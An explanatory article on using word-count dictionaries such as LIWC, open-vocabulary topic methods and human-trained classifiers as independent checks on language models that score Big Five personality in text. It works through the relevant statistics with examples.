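# Word-count tools and human-trained classifiers as checks on language models that judge personality in text

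## Why a second way of scoring personality in text is wanted

Researchers often use a large language model, called a judge model, to score the personality shown in a piece of writing. They give it the text and a short description of each trait, and it returns a number for each. The text may come from a person (an essay, a diary, Facebook posts) or from another language model told to write as a shy or talkative character. Older tools also produce trait scores, by counting words and sometimes weighting the counts with statistics from human writers. They are much cruder than a judge model, but they are attractive as a check on it because they work differently.

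### The Big Five and where a person's score comes from

Most of this work uses the Big Five, five broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between low and high. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, and extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers trust, kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism covers proneness to anxiety and low mood. "Extravert" is shorthand for someone near the high end of the extraversion scale.

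In a self-report, people answer a questionnaire about themselves. The Big Five Inventory, as described in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, has 44 statements, eight to ten per trait, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of them: "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others." In an observer report, someone else scores the person, either a friend who knows them or a stranger who has only read the text. Either kind of report can differ from the person's actual trait, because people flatter themselves and friends see only one side of a person.

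Inferring a trait from writing means using features of the text to estimate the score the writer would get by one of these routes. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* shows the usual set-up. ChatGPT rated 1,000 Facebook users from their 200 latest status updates, roughly 3,400 words a person. The users had also completed a 100-item questionnaire, and their scores on it are treated as the correct answers.

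Judge models have a mixed record of matching self-reports. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score people from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, though, GPT-5 mini's ratings of 518 people had almost no relation to their self-reports. A good result on one kind of text is therefore not enough reason to trust a judge model on another.

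Personality scores are harder to check for text written by a model, because there is no human author whose questionnaire score can serve as the standard. A model can fill in the questionnaire itself, but Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *PERSONA* that models' answers about themselves often differ from how they behave. That leaves two standards: the trait the model was told to show and the impression the text makes on human readers.

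### A judge model at work

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) includes its full judging prompt, which makes it a good example. The judge receives a dialogue, the name of the speaker to rate, and a rubric that describes each trait in one line, such as "sociable, energetic, assertive" for extraversion. The judge must rate only observed behaviour, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and choose 3 where the evidence is weak. It gives a score and a written reason for each trait.

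Other papers use different prompts. The one in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* tells GPT-4o to act as an expert psychologist and breaks each trait into narrower facets, such as gregariousness and excitement-seeking for extraversion. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) has GPT-4 assign a number from 1 to 5 to each one-sentence answer a model gives to a questionnaire item. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), the judge only labels each response introvert or extrovert.

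### One model writes an extravert and another confirms it

In one dialogue of the kind that Nagao and colleagues generated, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gets a persona prompt, an instruction to write as someone with stated traits: "You are active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative." It then chats for ten turns as a character called Alice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the dialogue using the rubric and might give Alice a 5 for extraversion.

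Two of the three words in the rubric line, "energetic" and "assertive", also appear in the persona prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote conversation from a prompt containing those words, and Gemini then scored the conversation for them. Gemini was not given the persona prompt, so its score of 5 shows that Alice's lines contained something a second model could detect. But both models learned what an extravert sounds like from large bodies of text that very probably overlap. *PsychAdapter*, a system that conditions a language model on trait scores, produced talk of friends and social activities for high extraversion and of solitary activities for low. The circularity problem is that if the shared training text portrays extraverts as louder and more sociable than people who score high on questionnaires, GPT-5.2 will write the caricature, Gemini will score it highly, and the experiment will look like a success.

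The standard precaution is to use a judge from a different company, as Nagao and colleagues did, and as *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* did to avoid "self-agreement bias". This helps against a model's preference for its own style, but much less against mistakes that models share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random picking. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and measured the correlation between their errors (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). The correlation was .42 between leading models from different companies and .40 between models from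 the same company. It was only .07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, so a difference in capability made errors far more independent than a difference in company did. Neither study tested personality judgments, where the overlap could well be larger or smaller.

Wen and colleagues report that models tend to give socially desirable scores when rating personality, and they attribute this to training on human feedback. Any two judges with that training could plausibly make the same mistake.

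*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) comes close to calling this practice worthless, arguing that a model's verdict on model output is circular by construction and that no better judge can fix this. That seems too strong, because a judge can be right for reasons that someone checks from outside. Feng and colleagues had three human experts rate 200 model responses on the judge's own 1-to-5 rubric. The experts' average ratings correlated about .91 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, and equally well with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is outside evidence for the judges' ratings, though the test was fairly easy because the responses ranged by design from heavily suppressed to heavily exaggerated traits.

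*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading. It followed two model families through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that this training changed how the models wrote far more reliably than what they preferred as judges. But the study was about predictable prose in short stories, and its result doesn't address the earlier stage, in which models learn from a mass of common text.

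Human raters can check a language model's scores independently, but they are expensive. The check by Feng and colleagues took 600 human ratings. Nagao and colleagues generated 2,160 dialogues in English and Japanese and needed five scores for each, or 10,800 ratings in total, and they used no human raters. A cheap second method that doesn't use a language model would fill this gap.

### Three kinds of check

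Most of the available tools are non-neural. A neural network passes a text through many layers of learned transformations, and what one word contributes depends on the words around it. A non-neural scorer counts words, phrases or topics, multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If "party" has a weight of 2 and "friends" a weight of 1, then "I always party with friends" and "I never party with friends" both score 3. Anyone can see exactly where such a score came from and how crude it is.

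Fixed word categories are the oldest of these tools. Researchers decide in advance which words belong together, and software such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) measures how often each category appears. Psychologists call this a closed-vocabulary method. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016) gives "love", "nice" and "sweet" as examples from the positive-emotion category. Researchers still have to argue that a category's frequency indicates a trait.

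The open-vocabulary approach uses word lists and topics whose groupings or weights are learned from data. Park and colleagues ran an algorithm over millions of Facebook messages to find topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur together. They then used the questionnaire scores of about 15,800 users to label topics by the personality of the people who used them most. A person's use of a topic is again a weighted sum of word frequencies, so the scoring is still non-neural.

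Classifiers trained on people's writing predict the trait score itself. A researcher collects writing from people with known questionnaire scores and fits a statistical model that combines all the text's features to predict those scores as closely as possible. Such a classifier is non-neural only if its inputs are frequencies and its weighting is linear. Many are not. For example, *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* assesses predictors that use embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. A check of this kind is fitted to human scores but still depends on a language model for its input.

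### The statistics of agreement

Comparing any of these methods with a judge calls for a few numbers. The commonest is the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose a judge gives five texts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a word list gives them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Both averages are 3. The judge's deviations from average are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the word list's are −1, −2, 1, 0, 2. The products of the paired deviations sum to 8, and the squared deviations sum to 10 for each method, so the correlation *r* is 8/10, or .80. If the judge had scored every text one point higher, *r* would be the same, so it can't be used to detect a uniform bias.

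Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, the share of the differences in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for. Here it is .64. Squaring is a useful check on correlations that look impressive, and it shrinks small ones proportionally more. GPT-5 mini's best result in the interview study, a correlation of .158 for conscientiousness, explains 2.5% of the variance.

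Nagao and colleagues had a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the same English dialogues. The table lists the correlations between the two judges alongside the words that the persona prompt and rubric share.

| Trait | Words in both persona prompt and rubric | *r* between judges | *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious | .76 | .58 |
| Conscientiousness | organized, reliable | .77 | .59 |
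| Extraversion | energetic, assertive | .82 | .67 |
| Agreeableness | none | .50 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | anxious | .90 | .82 |

Agreeableness, the one trait without a shared word, also has the weakest agreement, but five traits are too few to establish a connection. The weak agreement may instead reflect a lack of variation in the ratings. If nearly every dialogue comes out polite, both judges will give nearly the same rating throughout, which can lower *r*. The judges' average ratings for agreeableness were close, typically within about 0.3 of a point, which is consistent with this explanation. As Nagao and colleagues acknowledge, these figures show only that one model agrees with another.

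When raters assign labels instead of scores, researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two raters each label 80 of 100 texts extravert and 20 introvert, they would be expected to agree on 68 texts by chance (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the raters agree on 80 texts, kappa is (.80 − .68)/(1 − .68), or about .38, so 80% agreement can be rather poor. Kappa corrects only for chance, so two raters who share a prejudice can still have a high kappa.

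Convergent validity is agreement between different methods on the same trait, and discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement between traits that should differ. Researchers need to check both. Suppose a judge's extraversion scores correlate .50 with a word list's extraversion scores. That looks encouraging if they correlate only .10 with the word list's agreeableness scores. If they correlate .48 with agreeableness, both methods are probably responding to something general, such as cheerfulness, and the .50 is weak evidence that they measure extraversion.

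Feng and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make its answers more or less compassionate while holding a push towards outgoingness fixed. A single judge's agreeableness scores rose from about 85 to 98 out of 100, while its extraversion scores moved by less than two points. This is good evidence that the judge's scores distinguish the two traits, but a judge could also distinguish between caricatures of those traits.

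A word counter shares no training text with Gemini and works differently, so it may make different mistakes, but some could still overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human labels. Word counters differ from language models much more than decision models do, but the same wording can still mislead both. If GPT-5.2 fills Alice's lines with words about friends and excitement, a word list that counts those words as signs of extraversion will score her as high as Gemini does, whether or not real extraverts write that way.

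## Counting words in fixed categories

A closed-vocabulary program such as LIWC compares a text with a dictionary, which holds a list of words for each category, such as negative emotion or pronouns. Some entries are stems that end in an asterisk and accept any ending, so "happ\*" matches "happy", "happier" and "happiness". The scoring takes three steps:

1. Split the text into words. Someone has to settle small matters beforehand, such as whether "don't" is one word or two and whether a smiley counts as a word.
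2. Compare each word with the entries in every category, and add one to a category's count for each match. A word can belong to several categories. In LIWC, for example, a sadness word also counts towards negative emotion and towards the broader category of affective processes.
3. Divide each count by the total number of words.

For a text of *N* words, the score for category *c* is

$$s_c = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[w_i \text{ matches an entry in } c]$$

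where the bracketed term is 1 if the *i*-th word matches and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in the formula depends on word order, so shuffling the text leaves every score unchanged.

### Scoring one reply by hand

An assistant might give this 25-word reply to someone whose server won't start:

> Don't be afraid to start again. Kill the old process, then enter the port number. It should work well, and I am happy to help.

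A miniature dictionary is enough to show what happens. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, list some of the entries in the 2007 version of LIWC. "Afraid", "kill\*" and "numb\*" are in its negative-emotion category, and "well\*" and "happy" are in positive emotion. Adding the pronouns "I" and "it" gives these scores:

| Category | Matching words | Count | Score |
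|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | afraid, kill, number | 3 | 12% |
| Positive emotion | well, happy | 2 | 8% |
| Pronouns | it, I | 2 | 8% |

The reply scores more negative than positive, although most readers would call it reassuring. All three negative matches are wrong. "Don't" reverses "afraid", "kill" here means to stop a program, and "number" matches only because the stem "numb\*" accepts any ending. The positive matches are better, though "happy to help" is a polite formula and may reveal little about anyone's mood. The full LIWC dictionary has many more entries and could give different percentages, but it would make the same three mistakes.

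### LIWC and its relatives

Harvard researchers developed the General Inquirer in the 1960s, and it set the standard for later programs. *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis* (Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reviews its history along with those of DICTION and LIWC. For 12 of its categories, meant for political texts, several judges rated every word as positive or negative, strong or weak, and active or passive, producing more than 10,000 ratings. The original software also had rules for distinguishing a word's senses and accounting for word order. Eichstaedt and colleagues left those rules out of their comparison because they expected most people to use the dictionaries just to count words.

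Hart built DICTION in the 1980s to analyse the tone of 500 speeches by American presidents. It also combines its category percentages into five "master variables". Its certainty score, for example, adds standardised scores for four measures, including tenacity and word repetition, and subtracts those for four others, including ambivalence and self-reference. Eichstaedt and colleagues advise against using the master variables, because one misleading category can distort the sum and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell.

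LIWC began in the 1990s as a tool for studying why writing about their feelings seems to help people, and it became by far the most widely used of the three. By April 2020, its main versions had about 8,800 citations, compared with 2,700 for the General Inquirer and 280 for DICTION.

| Dictionary | Made for | Categories | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Inquirer | General text analysis | 182 | 8,281 words |
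| DICTION 5.0 | Political speeches | 31 | 8,578 words |
| LIWC2007 | Personal writing | 64 | Almost 4,500 words and stems |
| LIWC2015 | Personal writing | 73 | About 6,500 words |

The 2015 version of LIWC added categories for internet slang, references to women, orientation in time and various motives, along with 20 summary variables such as emotional tone. LIWC-22 followed in 2022. Each version has a published psychometrics manual with example words for the categories and statistical norms, which are the typical scores of large collections of text. Anyone who reports a LIWC score should name the version, since the same text can score differently when the word lists change.

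LIWC is a commercial product, but researchers can also use two well-known free resources. The NRC emotion lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions, including anger, trust and joy, and to positive or negative sentiment. Its makers collected the links by asking online workers about each word. Empath has about 200 ready-made categories and lets users make more from a few seed words. A neural network trained on a large body of fiction proposes other words that occur in similar contexts. Empath then counts words much as LIWC does, but because a neural model helped choose those words, it is somewhat less independent of a judge model than a dictionary built entirely by hand.

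### From percentages to a trait score

None of these categories is a personality trait. If negative-emotion words make up 4% of one person's writing and 2% of another's, the first person used them twice as often, but that alone doesn't show a difference in neuroticism. Even a sensible word list can be misinterpreted. Park and colleagues give the example of LIWC's "cognitive processes" category, which people use more when they have had an experience of unity with something larger than themselves. The most common words in the category are "all", "ever" and "every", so these people were probably talking about a greater whole. The category's label suggests a style of thinking, which may have had nothing to do with why they used these words.

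The simplest way to get a trait score is to take from earlier research the direction in which each category is linked to the trait. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, survey such links. Pennebaker and King, for instance, found in diaries, college assignments and other writing that neurotic people used more negative-emotion words and agreeable people used more articles ("a", "the"). Mehl and colleagues, who recorded 96 people's everyday speech over two days, found that extraverts used longer words. A researcher can turn directions like these into an index by standardising each percentage (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation) and then adding or subtracting the results. A bare-bones index would be

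$$\text{neuroticism} = z_{\text{negative emotion}} - z_{\text{positive emotion}}$$

where *z* is the standardised percentage. Someone one standard deviation above average on negative emotion and half a standard deviation below average on positive emotion would score 1.5. The average can come from published norms or from the batch of texts under study. Norms from human diaries could make nearly every assistant reply look extreme, while averages from the batch allow comparisons only within it.

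An index of this kind gives every category the same weight, and the links between language and traits are weak. Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the language of 65,896 Facebook users with their questionnaire scores. The standardised coefficients linking traits to language were typically no larger than about .15, roughly half the size of those for age and gender.

The emotion categories had the strongest links with nearly every trait, which is a more awkward finding for anyone building such an index. People who scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to use more positive or fewer negative words, and people high in neuroticism did the reverse. A cheerful text will therefore tend to get three high scores and one low one, whatever its writer is like. A judge model that also responds to cheerfulness could then agree with the index on all four traits because of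 that single cue.

The other option is to fit the weights to people's questionnaire scores, as in the classifiers described earlier, with category percentages as the inputs:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + \sum_c b_c\, s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the percentage for category *c*, $b_c$ is its weight and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted trait score. Mairesse and colleagues used category percentages in this way, along with other lexicon-based features, on about 2,500 essays. Golbeck and colleagues tried LIWC percentages with 167 Facebook users and had limited success. The fitted version handles overlapping categories better than an index of equal weights, and with all 73 categories of LIWC2015, its predictions correlate on average about .28 with self-reports. But its scores depend on who was in the sample and what they were writing. Researchers who report "LIWC extraversion" should specify whether they used fitted or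 equal weights.

### Why short texts give noisy scores

Some categories are much easier to measure than others, because a few words account for most of any text. Under Zipf's law, the English word in frequency rank *r* makes up roughly 0.1/*r* of all words. The most common word, "the", makes up about 10%, the next about 5% and the one after that about 3.3%. In the Facebook data that Eichstaedt and colleagues analysed, 96 words accounted for more than half of all the words people wrote.

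Most of these very common words are function words, the pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold a sentence together. English has fewer than 200 common function words. It has far more content words, such as "party", "afraid" and "server", which convey the subject matter, but each is rare. "The" alone occurs about as often as all emotion words combined. Function words also appeal to psychologists because people seldom choose them consciously, which makes them hard to fake, and because their frequencies across people roughly follow a bell curve, which suits standard statistics. Content-word frequencies are heavily skewed, with many people near zero and a few far above the rest.

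In 500 words drawn at random from the Facebook data, Eichstaedt and colleagues counted 56 pronouns and 11 words expressing negative emotion. A 150-word assistant reply with the same rates would contain about 17 pronouns and 3 negative-emotion words. (Assistants may well use fewer negative words than Facebook users do, which would make the problem worse.) If each word is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of a category's percentage is

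$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where *p* is the writer's long-run rate as a proportion. With *p* = .022 and *N* = 150, this comes to 1.2 percentage points on a rate of 2.2%, so the typical error is more than half the quantity itself. The table gives the same calculation for several lengths.

| Length | Expected negative-emotion words | Typical error | Expected pronouns | Typical error |
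|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 0.6 | 133% | 2.8 | 56% |
| 150 words | 3.3 | 54% | 16.8 | 23% |
| 500 words | 11 | 30% | 56 | 13% |
| 4,500 words | 99 | 10% | 504 | 4% |

Suppose a writer uses negative-emotion words at a steady rate of 2.2% and produces many 150-word replies. About one reply in six will contain at most one such word, and about one in nine will contain six or more. A researcher who compared one reply from each group could easily conclude that one was several times as negative as the other, even though the writer's habits hadn't changed. Real text is probably even noisier because emotion words come in clusters. Someone who writes "afraid" is likely to write "worried" soon afterwards.

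Noise of this size limits how well a word count can correlate with any other measure. Suppose, for illustration, that writers' true rates of negative-emotion words have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The variance of the true differences is then 0.25, and sampling error at 150 words adds about 1.44, so only about 15% of the variation in the counts reflects real differences between writers. Even if a judge model measured those differences perfectly, its scores would correlate only about .39 (the square root of .15) with the counts. A correlation of .2 or .3 on single replies could therefore come from either an excellent judge or a poor one.

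Eichstaedt and colleagues also measured how much text each person needs to supply. They counted the text as enough when at least 10 of LIWC's 73 categories had a statistically significant link to a trait, averaged over the Big Five. With 5,000 people, about 170 words each were enough. With 1,000 people, it took between 1,000 and 4,000 words each. With 150 people, they found no significant links to personality, even using everything each person had written, an average of 4,104 words. They note that these figures apply to open-ended searches through many categories, and that an experiment with a specific prediction may need less text. A persona prompt could also produce much larger differences than those among ordinary Facebook users.

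Pooling 30 replies of 150 words from the same model under the same persona prompt gives 4,500 words and cuts the typical error for negative emotion from 54% to about 10%. Word counts are therefore far better suited to comparing conditions in an experiment than to checking a judge's verdict on one reply. But pooling reduces only random error. If a model that answers programming questions keeps writing "kill the process", the tool will keep counting "kill" as negative emotion, and pooling 30 replies won't correct the score.

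### How often a match is wrong

Schwartz and colleagues checked 1,000 Facebook status updates that contained a word from LIWC2007's positive- or negative-emotion list. Three people judged whether the word contributed the intended emotion to its sentence, and the majority decided. They accepted 70.4% of the matches (67.9% of the positive ones and 72.8% of the negative ones). The judges were lenient, counting "Happy New Year" as a correct use of "happy". They also found the task hard, and all three agreed in only 74% of cases, compared with 34% expected by chance.

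One annotator then sorted a sample of 100 false matches by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense of the word | 38 | "living in a music video" |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "come to the play" |
| Negation | 16 | "Don't be afraid to fail" |
| Wishing for the emotion | 6 | "I wish I could… be happy" |
| Stem matching an unrelated word | 5 | "number" for "numb\*" |
| Other, such as sarcasm or another language | 24 | |

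The published counts add up to 104, so the shares are approximate. Ambiguous words caused more than twice as many errors as negation, which is usually the first objection people raise against word counting. Eichstaedt and colleagues later put negation at 21%, which seems to include the six cases of wishing; strict negation was closer to 15%.

Error rates can be much higher in other kinds of text. Schwartz and colleagues cite a check by Bantum and Owen (2009) on posts to an online support group for people with breast cancer. LIWC caught 88% of the emotion words that human readers had marked, but only 31% of its matches expressed the emotion. Differences in the two studies' standards may explain part of the gap between 31% and 70%. Still, a dictionary's accuracy on Facebook can't be assumed to hold for another kind of writing, since a word like "crude" can be an insult in a student essay and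 a kind of oil in an energy company's report.

A few common words can dominate a category, so one word that doesn't fit can badly distort its count. In LIWC2007's friends and sexual categories, two or three words produced half of all matches. For each category in three dictionaries, Eichstaedt and colleagues looked up the most frequent word's usual meaning in WordNet, a database of English word senses. In seven LIWC2007 categories (money, sadness, biological processes, sexual, health, friends and time), the usual meaning was not the intended one. "Honey", for example, was among the top words for friends. DICTION had six such categories, including liberation, where "left" was meant politically but usually means "departed".

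This test is rough. A word's usual meaning in WordNet may differ from its usual meaning on Facebook, where "honey" often refers to a person. The test also covers only the top of each list.

LIWC2015 had no mismatches on the same test, which is good evidence that its developers fixed the worst entries. Its emotion categories may still contain less serious false matches. Schwartz and colleagues' error rates come from the 2007 lists, so they may now be somewhat too high. Some fixes will also go out of date as word meanings change. LIWC2007 lists "sick" under negative emotion, for example, but by 2020 many young people were using it as praise.

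Schwartz and colleagues tried an automatic repair of their own, which removes words that are likely to be ambiguous. For each word they estimated how often it occurs as its commonest part of speech, and how often that part of speech has its commonest meaning. They multiplied the two proportions and squared the result:

$$\text{TSP}(w) = (p_{\text{part of speech}} \times p_{\text{sense}})^2$$

The probability is squared because the word must have its main meaning both in the mind of whoever wrote the dictionary and in the text. A word that is a verb 90% of the time, and has its main verbal meaning in 80% of those cases, scores (.9 × .8)², or about .52. Keeping only words above .5 raised the share of correct matches from 70.4% to 77.3% but discarded more than half of the matches. The authors recommend this cutoff for collections of millions of posts. In a 150-word reply, the cutoff would cut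 the expected number of negative-emotion matches from about three to one and a half, so the matches would be more accurate but the sampling noise would be considerably greater.

Dictionaries also disagree with one another, especially about emotion. Eichstaedt and colleagues ran all three programs on the same Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 1,000 words. For first-person singular pronouns, LIWC2015 correlated .92 with the General Inquirer and .80 with DICTION. But LIWC's negative-emotion score correlated only .56 with the General Inquirer's negative-affect score, so the two share less than a third of their variance. It correlated slightly more, at .61, with LIWC's own category for swearing. Someone who writes "damn, that octopus is good" is swearing but not unhappy, yet LIWC2007 lists "damn\*" under negative emotion.

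Eichstaedt and colleagues attribute the correlations between programs, even the .56, largely to words that the dictionaries share. If two lists both contain "hate", both scores rise whenever someone writes it, whether about their life or about Mondays. LIWC and the General Inquirer therefore don't provide two fully independent checks on a judge model.

Word counting is still useful despite these failures. Eichstaedt and colleagues found that dictionary results were broadly consistent with those from data-driven methods, and they recommend using the two together. Function-word categories largely avoid the ambiguity problem, since "the" and "I" have few other meanings. Counting is also repeatable. The same text, dictionary and settings will give the same score in ten years, whereas a company can update or withdraw the language model used as a judge. But repeatability has limited value. Hunter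 and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, point to a tension between this kind of reliability and validity, and a program that wrongly counts "number" as a sign of distress will repeat the error every time.

A better defence of word counting is that anyone can find its mistakes. LIWC2015 can highlight the matching words in a text, and Eichstaedt and colleagues recommend checking the most frequent words behind any result and, when a conclusion depends on them, having people rate a sample of matches. In the 25-word reply, the mistakes can be found in a minute. Deleting "kill\*" and "numb\*" from the dictionary lowers the negative-emotion score from 12% to 4%, and the one remaining match is the "afraid" in "don't be afraid". A judge model would very probably have understood that phrase. But when a judge model is wrong, there is no word list to correct, and nobody can recompute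 its score from the written reason it can supply.

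## Word lists and classifiers learned from human data

LIWC has several categories for social words but none for parties. On Facebook, talk of parties was one of the clearest signs of extraversion. Open-vocabulary methods can find links like this, but they need far more data than a dictionary.

### Differential language analysis

Schwartz and colleagues set out the standard procedure, called differential language analysis, in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*. They had status updates from about 75,000 volunteers who had taken a Big Five questionnaire through a Facebook app called myPersonality. Each person had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129. The procedure has four steps:

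1. Split the text into words, keeping emoticons and slang. Add phrases of two or three words if those words occur together much more often than chance would produce.
2. Keep the words and phrases that at least 1% of people use (24,530 of them here), and divide each person's counts by their total number of words.
3. For each word or phrase, fit a regression that links its frequency to the trait, with age and gender in the same equation.
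4. Throw out the links that don't survive a correction for the number of tests.

The test for phrases in step 1 is pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{phrase})}{\prod p(\text{word})}$$

Suppose "happy" makes up .002 of all words, "birthday" .001 and "happy birthday" .0005. If the two words were unrelated, the phrase would have a probability of .002 × .001, or .000002, so it occurs 250 times as often as chance predicts. Its score is the natural logarithm of 250, about 5.5. The cutoff varies between studies; Eichstaedt and colleagues kept phrases that scored above 3. Counting phrases removes some of the ambiguity of dictionary word counts. For example, people high in neuroticism wrote "sick of" unusually often, and "sick" in that phrase refers neither to illness nor to praise.

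The regression in step 3 is

$$\text{trait} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{frequency} + \beta_2\,\text{age} + \beta_3\,\text{gender} + \text{error}$$

and the researcher reads off $\beta_1$. Age has to be there because it affects language much more than personality does. "Homework" marks out Facebook users aged 13 to 18. If teenagers also score lower on conscientiousness, then without the control "homework" will look like a sign of carelessness when it is really a sign of being 15.

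Step 4 matters because the procedure runs so many tests. If 20,000 words had no link to a trait, about 1,000 of them would still pass the usual threshold of *p* < .05. Schwartz and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They started from .001, so with 20,000 features a word needs a *p*-value below .00000005. Eichstaedt and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is below .05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts everything up to that rank. With 20,000 tests, the threshold at rank 400 is .001. This procedure is meant to keep false links to about 5% of the accepted ones, whereas Bonferroni is meant to avoid any false links.

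Small samples yield almost no significant results. Schwartz and colleagues repeated their gender analysis on random subsets of users, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They found no significant words or phrases with 50 users, seven with 500, 1,489 with 5,000 and 13,152 with 50,000. Gender is also easier to detect from language than personality.

Many of the personality results are easy to guess. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you" more often, and introverts wrote "computer" and "reading". Less predictably, introverts mentioned anime and manga, and emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, church and the beach. The less obvious cues are arguably more useful for checking a judge model, because it could rate a character who mentions a party as extraverted from a stereotype alone, but few stereotypes of emotional stability include basketball. However, these cues are also the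 most likely to be specific to Facebook between 2009 and 2011 and to the app's mostly young users.

### Topics and how to score them

Individual words appear rarely, so researchers also group them into topics. The usual algorithm is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each message as a mixture of a few topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It assigns every word occurrence to a topic, then revises the assignments until words that tend to appear in the same messages also tend to be in the same topics. The researcher chooses the number of topics in advance. One of the 2,000 topics that Schwartz and colleagues produced consists of the days of the week, which the algorithm grouped without being given the words' meanings.

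The method that produced the topics used no information about personality, because the questionnaire scores were added only afterwards. A topic can therefore be a poor guide to personality, but no theory of personality shaped it.

A person's use of a topic is

$$p(\text{topic}\mid\text{user}) = \sum_{\text{words}} p(\text{topic}\mid\text{word})\; p(\text{word}\mid\text{user})$$

The second factor is the share of the person's words that a given word makes up. The first comes from the finished topic model, and is the share of that word's occurrences that belong to the topic. Here is an invented example for a party topic and someone who has written 1,000 words:

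| Word | Times used | Share of the person's words | Share of the word belonging to the topic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| party | 5 | .005 | .60 | .0030 |
| friends | 10 | .010 | .20 | .0020 |
| tonight | 4 | .004 | .30 | .0012 |

The products add up to .0062, so the party topic accounts for about 0.6% of what this person wrote. "Friends" occurs twice as often as "party" but contributes less, because most of its occurrences belong to other topics.

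Eichstaedt and colleagues say that topics handle ambiguous words better than dictionaries do, and give "play" as an example. With 50 topics, "play" ranked among the top ten words of only one, which mixed games and football. With 500, it appeared in five, which separated guitars from ball games and video games. With 2,000, it appeared in nine, several of them for different kinds of video game.

This advantage is limited when scoring a new text, because the formula splits "play" among its topics in the same proportions in every sentence. "I play guitar" gets a higher score for the guitar topic only because "guitar" also adds to it. Word order still makes no difference.

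Topic models also leave out most function words, which would otherwise turn up in every topic. These are the words that dictionaries measure best, so Eichstaedt and colleagues recommend adding the 200 most frequent words as separate features.

### One trait score from thousands of features

Differential language analysis produces a long list of separate links between language features and traits. To get a single extraversion score, a researcher has to combine them, and ordinary regression works poorly with thousands of overlapping features. If "happy" and "birthday" always occurred together in the data, and their standardised frequency predicted a trait with a total weight of 1, then weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 50 and −49 would all fit equally well. The last pair would give absurd predictions for anyone who wrote "happy" without "birthday".

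Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights $b_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - b_0 - \sum_j b_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j b_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is person *i*'s questionnaire score, $x_{ij}$ is that person's use of feature *j*, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the squared weights add up to 1 for the first pair, .5 for the second and 4,901 for the third. Ridge regression therefore splits the weight evenly, and shrinks both halves a little towards zero.

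Predictions from weak cues should also stay close to the average. If a well-calibrated predictor correlates .4 with self-reports, its scores will have only about 40% of the spread of the questionnaire scores. A researcher comparing such a predictor with a judge model should therefore standardise both sets of scores or use the correlation.

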